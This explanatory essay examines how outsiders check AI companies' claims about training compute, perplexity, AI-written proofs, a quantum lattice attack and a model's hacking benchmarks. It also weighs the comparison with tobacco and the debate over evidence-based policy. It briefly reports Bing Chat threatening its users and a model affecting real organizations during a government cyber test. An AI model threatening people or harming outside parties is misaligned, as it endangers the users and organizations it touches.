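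Outsiders usually have to estimate how much computation a model's training used. A common rule of thumb for the main stage of training is six operations per parameter (the model's adjustable numbers) per token of text it reads. A model with 200 billion parameters that reads 50 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10^25 operations, which is below California's threshold. If the company publishes neither number and an outsider guesses double the true value for both, the estimate is 2.4 × 10^26, well above the threshold.

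In December 2026, Anthropic said that outside estimates of the computation used to train its models had typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder, wrote that most of the Claude models released that year had taken fewer than 10^26 operations each, in many cases far fewer, according to the Chinese technology site 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). Outsiders can estimate how many chips a company has, but not how it divides them between training, experiments and customers. The figure is worth confirming because a low one helps Anthropic look efficient and keeps individual models under legal thresholds, though that interest isn't evidence that the figure is false.

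In *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum user who supports compute limits argued that the disclosure was bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because a dangerous model might not need one. Another user replied that the word "most" in the disclosure meant Anthropic's strongest models could have used more. A policymaker told only that Claude models take fewer than 10^26 operations would miss that possibility.

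Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, suggested in *Perplexity and Intelligence* that developers compare models by perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Better models have lower perplexity, and a model that always gave the correct next token a one in four chance would have a perplexity of 4. Pachocki published OpenAI's own perplexity values, even though they help competitors see where the company stands. Eight days later, in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that developers would have to show adequate safeguards before each step up.

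OpenAI measured perplexity on its own internal source code, as KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains. GPT-3.5 had a value of about 0.99 on a logarithmic scale, or a perplexity of about 2.7 if OpenAI used natural logarithms. A model is less likely to have seen a private test set in training, but nobody outside the company can repeat the measurement. The same model would also have a different perplexity on other text.

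Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, responded for Anthropic by publishing the company's own perplexity values and offering to collaborate. He objected that perplexity is easy to game and misses much of what makes a model capable. It reflects only the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and not the reinforcement learning that later teaches it to write code or solve science problems. A company close to an agreed limit could therefore make its model much more capable through more reinforcement learning without changing its perplexity. Cigarette makers had a similar opportunity when official tar figures depended on how a machine smoked the cigarettes.

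The two companies' values also can't be compared directly. *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* (Faisal, 2026) reports Kaplan's observation that each company measures on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the curves are comparable. Setting a common limit would require a shared text and someone to run the test. Anthropic's curve ends with three internal models from August, September and November 2026. The public can't use these models, so for now outsiders have to take the company's word for their values.

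## Which claims held up when outsiders checked them?

Outsiders can't repeat Anthropic's perplexity measurements, but they can check a proof the company had published less than two weeks earlier. On November 23, 2026, Anthropic released an AI-written proof of VP ≠ VNP, a conjecture about the limits of computation that dates from the late 1970s. OpenAI released its own proof later the same day. Both proofs are correct, which outsiders can confirm without trusting either company.

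### Proofs that a computer can check

The conjecture compares two ways of turning a square grid of numbers into a single number. If a grid has a and b in the top row and c and d in the bottom row, its determinant is ad − bc and its permanent is ad + bc. In larger grids, both formulas add or subtract every product formed by taking one number from each row and column. A grid with 20 rows has more than two quintillion such products. Mathematicians have long had a shortcut for the determinant, but the fastest known method for the permanent takes about 2^n steps for a grid with n rows.

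The two proofs show that the permanent has no comparable shortcut. Any method that uses only addition and multiplication needs a number of steps that eventually outgrows every fixed power of n, even n^100. The computer scientist Aaronson (2026) compares the two results in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Ignoring constants, the minimum number of steps has (log n)^(4/3) in the exponent in Anthropic's proof and (log n)^(5/4) in OpenAI's, so Anthropic's result is slightly stronger. Both minimums are far below 2^n.

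Each company also published a version in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Aaronson writes that this certifies the proofs well beyond what a journal would normally require.

A person still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the announcement says. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that looks right but is false. It states that a^n + b^n never equals c^n when a, b, c and n are natural numbers and n is at least 3. This is false because Lean counts 0 as a natural number, and 0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3. Lean will accept the statement as well formed but reject any attempt to prove it.

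A more likely problem is a formal statement that is true but covers less than the paper does. In October 2026, OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, 290 of them with Lean code. In about 38 of those 290, according to Xena, the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered every main theorem, but it would be wrong to describe roughly one in eight of the 290 papers as "verified in Lean".

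Running the check can also take more computing power than most people have. When Anthropic asked the blog's author to look at its 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, the author's computer ran out of memory. The author would not vouch for the proof until Anthropic gave temporary access to a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

People can also exaggerate the importance of a correct proof. VP ≠ VNP is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP, the conjecture that some problems are much harder to solve than their solutions are to check. In *VP ≠ VNP* (2026), a post on the blog Computational Complexity, the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow calls the new theorem the year's most important result in the field so far. But he explains that it doesn't imply P ≠ NP, because methods limited to addition and multiplication may be much weaker than ordinary computer programs.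 Aaronson said the theorem had raised his confidence in P ≠ NP from 95 to 96 percent.

### A theorem announced before its proof

OpenAI gave outsiders nothing to check when it announced an earlier result. On a press call, the company said an internal model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can develop a singularity in finite time. That means a quantity such as the fluid's speed becomes infinite. The Next Web reported that OpenAI had not published the proof, while two mathematicians working on closely related problems had posted preprints with Lean code. One of them, Levent Alpöge, works for Anthropic, but his employer doesn't affect whether the code is correct.

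OpenAI then published a paper and a version of the proof in Lean. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes its Navier-Stokes proof*, these narrowed the claim in ways the announcement had not, and OpenAI said it would not claim the million-dollar Millennium Prize for the problem. A reporter who wrote "OpenAI solves Navier-Stokes" after the call would have had to qualify that statement once the proof was published.

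Outsiders still can't check other parts of the announcement. OpenAI said that about 10,000 AI agents had worked for 88 hours, or roughly 100 years of work for a single agent, at a cost of millions of dollars. Confirming a theorem in Lean doesn't show how many agents worked on it, what they cost or how much help people gave them. Someone who wants to know whether AI is making research cheaper needs that information more than the theorem.

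### An attack that works on paper

Cryptographers confirmed another of Anthropic's mathematical results but found that it had little immediate effect on security. Lattice cryptography relies on problems about regular arrangements of points in hundreds of dimensions, which are thought to be hard even for quantum computers. Two US standards for protecting data from future quantum computers, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use structured lattices, whose repeating algebraic patterns make them more efficient but may also help attackers.

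On November 30, 2026, Anthropic published a quantum algorithm that attacks certain structured-lattice problems in "quasi-polynomial" time. For a lattice with a fixed number of structured blocks, each of size n, the attack takes about n^(c log n) steps, where c is a constant. This grows much more slowly than an exponential such as 2^n. If c is 1 and the logarithm is base 2, doubling n from 256 to 512 raises the number of steps from 2^64 to 2^81, while 2^n rises from 2^256 to 2^512.

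The formula alone doesn't show whether the attack is practical, because that depends on the value of c. When n is 256, the attack takes 2^64 steps if c is 1 but 2^1024 if c is 16. The Cryptography Incident Review Group (CIRG), a panel of 21 cryptographers, estimated in its *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) that the attack would take far more than 2^1000 quantum operations, a number with 302 digits, even against the smallest versions of the two standards. The best earlier attacks need vastly fewer operations, and even those attacks are far beyond anyone's reach.

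The attack's speedup appears as the blocks get larger, but ML-KEM and ML-DSA provide extra security by adding more blocks while keeping the block size at 256, which limits the attack. CIRG concluded that the attack "falls far short of compromising the current NIST standards", though it expects researchers to improve the attack soon. NIST, the US agency responsible for the standards, said on December 3 that it had assessed the research and remained confident in them (NIST, 2026). NIST was judging its own standards, so the panel's published estimate of the computation required for the attack is better evidence.

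Anthropic did not exaggerate the threat, though a headline saying that AI had broken post-quantum encryption would have. Otto (2026), in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention*, reports that the company had concluded the method could not become a real-world threat. It shared drafts with independent cryptographers and the US government two weeks before publication, then published the papers so that others could check them.

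The panel's independence is open to some question because Steve Weis, a security engineer at Anthropic, announced its formation. Weis said it was not an Anthropic group, and its members serve in a personal capacity, according to Otto (2026), in *Cryptographers form review group in the midst of rumors over encryption discoveries*. The panel's membership matters less than the public papers, which any cryptographer who distrusts the panel can use to redo its estimate.

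Only a small group of people can check a second set of findings from the same weeks. In a joint statement on December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) said their researchers had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. The companies said these weaknesses were unrelated to the lattice papers and posed no immediate threat to the public. They had reported the details to the US government and had a good reason not to publish them, since attackers could use them.

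US officials confirmed part of this account. In a statement quoted in *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026), three government bodies said that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some systems in use, and that these did not present "an immediate and widespread threat". That wording does not rule out a threat that is immediate but narrow. The companies' plans also suggest that the weaknesses are serious. Anthropic and OpenAI are moving their systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, several years earlier than planned, and the expense makes it less likely that they are doing so for publicity.

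### Half of a claim about hacking

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview and described it as a leap in finding and exploiting software flaws. Finding a flaw might mean noticing a line of code that could corrupt a computer's memory, and exploiting it means working out the exact input that lets an attacker take control. Anthropic gave the model only to selected organizations, which used it to secure their own software in a program called Project Glasswing. Skeptics suspected that the warnings about the model were marketing.

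Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examined the two skills separately. For exploitation, it combined about 15 benchmarks into one index and compared Mythos Preview with the trend since early 2025. The model was about seven months ahead of the trend, with a 90 percent confidence interval of three to 13 months. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead, with an interval of one to five months. Even the low end of Mythos Preview's interval supports the claim that it was an unusual advance.

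Some of the evidence for this outside check came from vendors. Much of the improvement came from four tests. Anthropic created and ran one of them, and many of the scores for OpenAI's models came from OpenAI's system cards. But the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) ran another of the four, a set of simulated network attacks.

In the main simulation, a model had to complete 32 steps to take over a corporate network, and AISI estimated that a person would need 20 hours to do this. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview finished in three of ten attempts and was the first model to finish. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6. But the simulated network had no defenders, and setting off security alerts carried no penalty, so AISI couldn't say whether the model would succeed against a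 well-defended system.

The evidence on finding flaws is harder to interpret. Across 21 notable organizations, the number of serious vulnerabilities on public record was 2.4 times the typical monthly level of 2025 in April and 3.6 times that level in May. The increase is consistent with Anthropic's claim, but it could also come from more searching, because Project Glasswing included up to $100 million in credits for using the model. If the organizations spent 3.6 times as much on searching, an older model that found the same number of flaws per dollar would have produced the same increase.

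Separating Mythos Preview's ability from the effect of the money spent would require giving it and an older model the same code and budget. The closest thing to such a test was a scan of curl, a widely used program for transferring data that several AI tools had already scanned. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better at finding problems than the earlier tools. Epoch AI takes this as a sign that earlier models were already good at the task. That is reasonable, but curl is one of the most heavily checked programs in the world and may have had few flaws left to find.

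Epoch AI concludes that the jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws was real but that the practical gain in finding them is unclear. Citing the review as confirmation of "a leap in cyber skills" would therefore overstate its findings. The model's main advantages in finding flaws may be fewer false alarms and better judgments about which flaws matter, both of which would save security staff time.

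### When a different test gives a different answer

In an older case, outsiders did not reproduce a score that OpenAI reported when it announced its o3 model in December 2024. The score on FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, was far above any earlier model's. In April 2025, Epoch AI, which had built the benchmark, tested the public version of o3 and got a much lower score. Epoch AI suggested that OpenAI might have used a better harness or more computing power, and noted that the two tests had used different sets of problems. An OpenAI employee said the company had optimized the released model for speed and everyday use.

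Both scores may therefore have been accurate, as with the two versions of Llama 4 on the Arena leaderboard, but it would have been a mistake to attribute the December score to the product that people could use in April. Epoch AI was also in an awkward position, because OpenAI had paid for FrontierMath and had access to most of its problems. Epoch AI disclosed the funding only around the time of the o3 announcement, and some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about it. The dispute is not evidence about current ability, since AI models now prove conjectures that had been open for decades.

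GitHub's claim that its Copilot assistant makes programmers faster also depended on the setting. In GitHub's randomized trial, programmers wrote a small web server from scratch, and those with Copilot finished much sooner. In 2025, METR ran a trial with experienced developers working on large open-source projects they knew well. These developers took longer when they could use AI tools, even though they believed the tools had sped them up. The trials don't contradict each other, because a tool can speed up writing a small standard program and still slow down an expert working on familiar code.

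METR's result is also out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, and some held back the tasks on which they expected it to help most, so measurements from the remaining tasks were probably too low. METR said in February 2026 that AI was likely speeding developers up more than it had a year earlier, but that the new data were poor evidence of how much.

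Early outside tests can also understate a model's abilities. AISI originally reported that Mythos Preview could not complete Cooling Tower, a simulated attack on an industrial system. Epoch AI explains that some early tests used a weaker internal version of the model, not the one Anthropic gave to its partners. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that a newer version completed Cooling Tower in three of ten attempts and the corporate network attack in six of ten. With so few attempts, the rise from three to six on the network attack could easily be luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before.

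Errors in an answer key, like those in Humanity's Last Exam, can have the same effect. Suppose a model correctly solves 49 of 50 physics problems, but the answer key is wrong on three of those 49. The model will score 92 percent until someone corrects the key, and 98 percent afterward. As models get better, errors in the key will account for a larger share of their apparent failures.

### Why these cases can't give a rate of exaggeration

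Counting the cases above wouldn't reliably show how often vendors exaggerate, because outsiders didn't choose these claims at random. They could check the proofs because the companies published them, and Mythos Preview because Anthropic gave AISI access to it. People looked closely at o3 and Llama 4 partly because the announced results seemed surprisingly good, and courts mostly examine claims that somebody has sued over.

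These reasons for checking claims skew a count in different directions. Suppose vendors make 1,000 claims in a year and exaggerate 200 of them. If skeptics choose which claims to check, they might check 30 percent of the exaggerated claims and 5 percent of the sound ones. If vendors decide which claims outsiders can check, outsiders might check 2 percent of the exaggerated claims and 20 percent of the sound ones. The table gives the results.

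| Who chooses the claims | Exaggerated claims checked | Sound claims checked | Share of checked claims that are exaggerated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| Vendors | 4 | 160 | 2% |

The true rate is 20 percent in both rows. Checking more claims in the same way would only make the wrong answer look more precise, because the larger sample would have the same bias. The real cases mix both kinds of selection in unknown proportions, so nobody can correct for the bias.

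Vendors also choose which results to announce. If a company tries to break ten encryption systems and publishes only the one attack that works, outsiders can confirm that attack and still get the wrong idea of how capable the model is. CIRG asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems they failed to break and how much effort they spent on each. The antidepressant literature lacked the same information when failed trials went unpublished.

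To estimate how often vendors exaggerate, researchers would first need a complete list of claims, such as every numerical performance claim in the launch documents of ten named vendors over one year. They would sample the list at random and decide before testing what counts as exaggeration. They might count a claim as exaggerated if the released model, tested independently with the settings the vendor described, falls short of the claimed score by more than the margin of error. They would also have to record inflated wording separately, because a vendor can overstate what a reproducible score shows.

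A sample of 100 claims would be enough for a rough estimate. If 20 turned out to be exaggerated, the 95 percent confidence interval would run from about 13 to 29 percent. Researchers would have more trouble with the claims they couldn't test, such as those about internal models, private test sets or the cost of a training run. If they could test only 70 of the 100 and found 14 exaggerated, the share for the whole sample could be anywhere from 14 percent, if every untested claim was sound, to 44 percent, if none was. Leaving out the 30 untested claims would give 20 percent, but that assumes vendors are just as accurate when nobody can check their claims.

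Even a well-drawn sample would show how often claims hold up only for the kinds of claims it included. A second tester can try to find the correct benchmark score, but a conclusion about safety may not have a right answer. METR, for example, agreed with Anthropic's rating of the risk from misalignment but not with the company's argument for it, so a researcher would have trouble classifying that review as either "confirmed" or "exaggerated".

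## Is the comparison with tobacco fair?

Nobody knows how often AI vendors exaggerate, so people often argue from the record of another industry, usually tobacco. Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) made an early academic case in *The Grey Hoodie Project* that big technology companies influence universities much as cigarette makers once did. They asked readers to imagine a large health policy conference in December 2019 that tobacco companies had mostly paid for, with many speakers on their payroll, alluding to NeurIPS, the machine learning conference held that month. The comparison fits sessions on AI's harms better than the rest of the program, because most NeurIPS papers are about making models work, and it is unsurprising that companies selling AI take part in that research.

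The argument runs roughly like this:

1. AI vendors profit when people believe their claims.
2. They control the data that others need to check those claims.
3. Outsiders check late, if at all.
4. All this was true of tobacco companies, and their research proved untrustworthy.
5. So vendors' claims deserve the suspicion that tobacco research gets now.

That suspicion is severe. Some medical journals refuse to publish any research that tobacco companies paid for.

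### Profit, data and delay

AI vendors profit when people believe their claims, but so do companies whose claims are true, such as seat belt makers. How soon a false claim would lose the company money matters more. Smokers couldn't tell that light cigarettes were no safer than regular ones, because lung cancer takes decades to develop. Customers can often find out within days whether a chatbot does a job, though users can misjudge this, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial did. But customers have no way to find out whether a model would help a stranger make a weapon. The profit motive is therefore a stronger reason to distrust vendors' claims about safety than their claims about everyday usefulness.

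AI vendors may have more control over data than tobacco companies did. Researchers could count deaths among smokers without help from Philip Morris. By 1954 the American Cancer Society had found a death rate 52 percent higher among smokers, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025). Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare technology companies to oil companies that alone held the data on how fossil fuels affect the climate. Scientists at technology companies generally sign nondisclosure agreements and need approval to publish. The comparison fits social media better than chatbots, which outsiders can at least test, but AI vendors still keep their internal records private.

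Outside checks of AI claims range from very fast to impossible. Anyone with a big enough computer can check a proof in Lean, and testers caught the Llama 4 discrepancy within days, whereas the FTC took four decades to withdraw its guidance on tar. But an AI model may last only a year, while a cigarette brand stays on sale for decades, so a careful two-year study of a model can come out after the model is off the market.

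Even if these three features matched exactly, they would only justify checking vendors' claims. Tobacco research lost its credibility because of both the companies' incentives and what people found in their files. Drug companies also profit when people believe their claims, they hold the trial data, and their claims are often checked late. Doctors still use their trials but allow for the kind of bias that Cochrane measured. Pharmaceuticals are probably the closer comparison for AI, because many drugs work but their makers still present the evidence too favorably.

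### Warnings that also advertise

People at AI companies tell the public that their products might kill everyone, which tobacco companies didn't do. In September 2026, the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that the people building AI believe it could end humanity within the decade. Evan Hubinger, who still works there, put the chance of extinction from AI in the next ten years at more than 10 percent.

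Critics often reply with the word "criti-hype", which Lee Vinsel of Virginia Tech coined for "criticism that both feeds and feeds on hype". He originally aimed the term at critics. Pluralistic's *Ayyyyyy Eyeeeee*, a 2023 essay, cites people who accused Facebook of hacking users' brains to control their behavior. Facebook had little evidence that it could do this, but the accusation helped it sell advertising and drew attention away from more ordinary complaints, such as tax avoidance and buying up competitors.

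In Jacobin's *AI Doomsaying Is an Aggressive Sales Pitch* (2026), Richard Seymour applies the idea to the companies' own staff. He accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere, but argues that a machine able to destroy humanity also sounds like one worth enormous investment. Marx (2026), in *Big AI Wants You to Believe It Could Destroy the World*, also thinks such stories impress investors. Hiscott (2025), in *Smokescreen*, describes a different possible benefit to the companies. If regulators come to believe that only the companies can handle the danger, they may let the companies oversee themselves.

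Vendors' disclosures offer some support for this view. Developers' reporting on environmental costs, bias and data labor has declined or stayed minimal, while Anthropic and Google publish long documents on catastrophic risk. A company that wanted to advertise its power would make the same choice, since a model that could help build a weapon sounds more impressive than one that wastes electricity. A company whose staff sincerely believed that catastrophe mattered most would also make that choice.

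In April 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also accused Anthropic, a competitor, of fear-based marketing over Claude Mythos Preview (Neowin, *Sam Altman says Anthropic's using fear-based marketing to promote Mythos*). Epoch AI later found that the model's jump in exploiting software flaws was real, so an important part of Anthropic's warning was true, although the warning was also good publicity.

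Coxon insisted that his warning was not a marketing stunt. Serazio (2026), in *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch*, replies that a warning can be "both alarmist and advertising" whatever the speaker intends, and that the risks can be real even while OpenAI and Anthropic consider selling shares to the public. This seems right, but it limits what the criti-hype argument can prove.

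A vendor's commercial motive is a reason to give its warning little weight, but it doesn't show that the danger is imaginary. If a reader thinks a danger has a 10 percent chance of being real, and the vendor would issue the same warning either way, the reader should stay at 10 percent. If the vendor is twice as likely to warn when the danger is real, the odds go from 1:9 to 2:9, or about 18 percent. The warning should lower the reader's estimate only if vendors are more likely to warn when a danger is false than when it is real, which the critics haven't shown.

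Seymour also makes an argument that doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that a language model has no more goals of its own than a thermostat, so theories in which a model pursues hidden aims mistake a way of describing its behavior for the cause of that behavior. Even if he is right, what a model does can be dangerous. Claude Mythos 5 affected real organizations during the UK AI Security Institute's test, and they had the same problem whether or not the model had goals.

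### No secret files so far

The best-known evidence against the tobacco industry came from its own files, which showed that companies' research had confirmed the harm they publicly disputed. Similarly, Bommasani and colleagues report that ExxonMobil's researchers modeled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy while the company called such projections speculative. Nobody has produced comparable files showing that an AI developer had proof of grave harm from its models and denied it.

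In some respects AI developers have done the reverse of what tobacco companies did, by reporting evidence that their own products may be dangerous. Tobacco regulators never had such help. Bommasani and colleagues argued that evidence of danger was growing by quoting OpenAI, Anthropic and Google on their own models, including Google's statement that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed an early warning threshold for cyberattacks. Their report, which promotes "trust but verify", therefore took much of its evidence of danger from vendors.

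The lack of known secret files is only mildly reassuring. The tobacco industry's files came out only after decades and many lawsuits, and the AI industry is young. A company can also avoid creating such files. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, employees told Congress that Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data, including data on children using its virtual reality headsets. These allegations concern headsets and social media, not AI models, but an AI company's lawyers might give similar advice.

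AI companies have already kept silent in milder ways than tobacco companies did. In February 2023 Microsoft released Bing Chat, an assistant that sometimes threatened its users. Microsoft fixed the problem but never published a report on its cause, according to *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*. The company may have had nothing terrible to hide, but other developers lost a chance to learn from the mistake.

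### What blanket disbelief would cost

Medicine could exclude tobacco scientists because it had many other experts on lungs, but AI has fewer independent experts. Hiscott cites a 2020 study of a few prestigious universities in which 88 percent of AI faculty, and 97 percent of those in ethics, had at some point received money from a big technology company or worked for one. A government that refused to hear from any of them would lose most of the AI specialists at those universities. Since the count includes any past grant or job, it is weak evidence of how dependent these people are today. Bak-Coleman and colleagues, who are also very worried about industry influence, don't want a complete separation between companies and universities, partly because academics would lose access to data.

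Disbelief has also been a poor guide to what AI can do. In 2023 Pluralistic described AI as mostly good for "spam, party tricks, and marginal improvements" to some creative work. Models have since proved conjectures that were open for decades and taken over simulated corporate networks. A minister who had discounted every vendor's claim since 2023 would have avoided believing some exaggerations but been unprepared for AI-assisted hacking.

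*Tech Bros Cry Wolf* (Jones, 2026), an essay for the campaign Pull The Plug, is an example of distrust going too far. Jones fairly criticizes journalists for repeating the extinction percentages without asking what supported them, since nobody can check a forecast of 10 percent. But he also states that there is no evidence of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then do the same. METR, which doesn't sell AI, had by then judged it plausible that Anthropic's models had crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. That judgment is evidence, though it doesn't establish that AI will improve itself out of human control.

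Doubting the extinction percentages isn't manufactured doubt, because those figures were never well supported. But people also use the same dismissal, "they would say that", on well-supported findings such as the AI Security Institute's test results. If that is accepted as a sufficient answer, a company that opposes regulation can use it against any inconvenient evidence from a competitor. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, gave a senator much the same answer about Anthropic's report on Claude-assisted hacking. LeCun may have believed it, as Jones surely believes what he wrote. Doubt is manufactured only if an interested party spreads it, but the argument can come from a sincere critic.

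### The dispute over evidence-based policy

In September 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the most advanced AI models, arguing that regulation had to be based on empirical evidence. Stephen Casper, David Krueger and Dylan Hadfield-Menell wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* partly in response to arguments like his. They call evidence irreplaceable, but they think a government that demands too much of it before acting will neglect risks that are new or hard to measure. They point out that the space shuttle Challenger had flown nine successful missions before it exploded in 1986. If every launch had carried a one in ten risk of disaster, nine successes would still have had a 39 percent chance.

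They also worry that companies facing regulation help produce the evidence. If only a vendor has the data that could prove harm, waiting for proof before regulating lets the vendor decide how long the wait lasts. They call the tactic of disputing risks and asking for more research the "Deny and Delay Playbook" and trace it through the debates over tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change.

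Their main target is *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy*, an article by Rishi Bommasani and 16 co-authors. Bommasani's group would not see itself as arguing for delay. It asked for a high standard of evidence if governments adopt "highly committal" policies, but it also supported testing models and reporting incidents. Several of the group also wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which Newsom requested in the month of the veto. That report goes further. It counts history, modeling and simulation as evidence, since people can know that a nuclear weapon would cause enormous harm without seeing one explode. It also recommends policies that generate evidence, such as outside testing and protection for whistleblowers.

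The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. Banning a food ingredient is substantive regulation, while requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. They accept that scientific uncertainty can be a legitimate reason to postpone substantive rules, but they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because those rules produce the missing information.

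Simple arithmetic supports requiring stronger proof for more expensive rules. If a possible harm would cost $500 million, a $400 million ban that would certainly prevent it is worthwhile only if the harm is more than 80 percent likely. A $10 million reporting requirement with an even chance of leading officials to prevent the harm is worthwhile if the harm is more than 4 percent likely. A government that demanded 80 percent confidence for both would wrongly reject the reporting requirement whenever the likelihood of harm was between 4 and 80 percent.

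The remaining dispute is mostly about whether calls for more research would speed up action or delay it. The Bommasani article proposed four milestones, including a list of AI risks and research on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond existing technology. Casper and colleagues call these milestones too vague for anyone to know when they have been met. They note that Martin Casado, a partner at the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, wanted no departure from existing regulation until people understood AI's marginal risks. The concept is sensible, but someone with money in AI companies can also use it to justify waiting indefinitely.

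Casper and colleagues also found that five of the 17 authors had company ties that the article didn't disclose, including a vice president of AI research at Meta. The authors added a note in October 2024 that some affiliations were unlisted, without naming them, and listed ties for several authors in a revised version in July 2025. They should have disclosed these ties from the start, but readers can still judge the article's reasoning for themselves, which they can't do with a test that a vendor ran in private.

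*Pitfalls* is less convincing when it asks readers to guess which of three calls for caution came from a 1965 tobacco hearing, which from a 1990 paper against action on climate change, and which from a 2024 letter about SB 1047. The three are hard to tell apart, but honest people also ask for evidence before they act, so the resemblance can't show that the 2024 letter was a stalling tactic.

### When the claim is accurate and the problem remains

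Some critics of the industry think it is a mistake to pay so much attention to exaggeration. Liberal Currents' *Deflating “Hype” Won’t Save Us* argues that the problem with AI is "who and what it's useful for", and that many harms would continue if every advertisement were honest. One of its examples is a US State Department program that uses AI to find visa holders whose posts conflict with foreign policy. According to the essay, mistakes don't defeat the purpose of such a program, because people who can't predict whom it will flag are more likely to keep quiet. Making the software more accurate would not answer the objection to using it that way.

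The essay's argument about wages bears more directly on manufactured certainty. An employer who says that AI could do a worker's job gains bargaining power if the worker believes it, even if the software is mediocre and nobody has tested it yet. Accuracy still matters, because a worker who knows that the software fails at half the job can challenge the employer's claim. The essay grants that correcting false claims is important, though rarely sufficient.

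Attention to hype can also distort regulation. *To Be, Or Not To Be?* (2024) describes the campaign for the EU's AI Act to ban software that claims to read people's emotions. Early drafts focused on mass emotional manipulation, which the paper treats as a fantasy, until advocates redirected attention to actual harms. The paper's examples of such harms include the software's use in hiring and criminal investigations. Vinsel has made a related complaint, summarized in NEPC's *Start Where the Pain Is*, that many academics who denounce the harms of technology prefer to study hyped inventions that few people use yet.

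The tobacco comparison helps little with these questions. Smokers could have learned most of what they needed to know from an honest cigarette advertisement, but an employer who learned from an honest AI advertisement what the software can do would still not know whether to use it to replace people.

### Mechanisms and motives

The comparison holds up best when it concerns how companies influence evidence. They publish the favorable results, support researchers whose methods already suit them, and choose tests on which their products do well. Bak-Coleman and colleagues find these practices in both tobacco and technology, and stress that the practices typically involve no fraud. A company can do all of this without knowing or even suspecting that its product is deadly.

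The motives are a much weaker match. Tobacco executives protected a product they had good reason to think was killing their customers. AI developers sell a product with large benefits and uncertain dangers, and some of them talk about the dangers often. Bommasani and colleagues use tobacco as a case study but say explicitly that they aren't suggesting AI companies have the same motives. They also note that a person can greatly reduce the risk from tobacco by not smoking but can't opt out of AI's effects on society, which makes outside scrutiny more important for AI.

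Mohamed Abdalla, who wrote *The Grey Hoodie Project* with his brother, told the New Statesman that he was concerned about the process by which Google operated, though he didn't think the company had a malicious plan. Even if he agreed with the outcome, he said, a bad process could eventually "be used against us" under different leadership.

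## How should a reader weigh and cite a vendor's claim?

Vendors' claims often reach policymakers as a single sentence in someone else's document. Suppose a legislative aide, preparing for a hearing on jobs, reads in a briefing that "AI can now do 41 percent of remote work, up from 2.5 percent a year ago." Both numbers are real scores on the Remote Labor Index (RLI), a benchmark of freelance projects, but they don't support the briefing's claim, as the aide could find out in an afternoon.

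### Find the first source

The larger number comes from a table on Anthropic's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*, which gives it as exactly 41.3 percent. Anthropic announced the model on November 9, 2026, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) reported the smaller number in *Remote Labor Index*, the paper that introduced the benchmark. The aide needs both documents, because misreading either number would make the comparison wrong.

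Original sources usually contain details that later ones leave out. Anthropic's table labels the 41.3 percent "High effort", a setting for how much work the model does on a task. The same row gives 17.9 percent for the previous version, Fable 5.1, 21.3 percent for Claude Opus 5.5 and 20.8 percent for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The "AI" in the briefing was therefore one model, and the next best model in the row scored about half as much.

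According to a note under the table, Fable 5.2 took the tests with its safeguards on. When those safeguards flag a question about biology or hacking, a different Claude model may answer it. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble this caused for outside testers of the earlier Fable 5. The testing firm Artificial Analysis recorded a switch to the weaker Opus 4.8 on roughly 8 percent of the tasks in its main index. Some testers tried to measure Fable 5 alone, while others counted refusals and switches as part of the product. Both choices are reasonable, but the resulting scores measure different things. Few freelance design or audio projects are likely to set off the safeguards, so this probably matters little for the RLI score.

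### Find out who ran the test, who paid and who held the data

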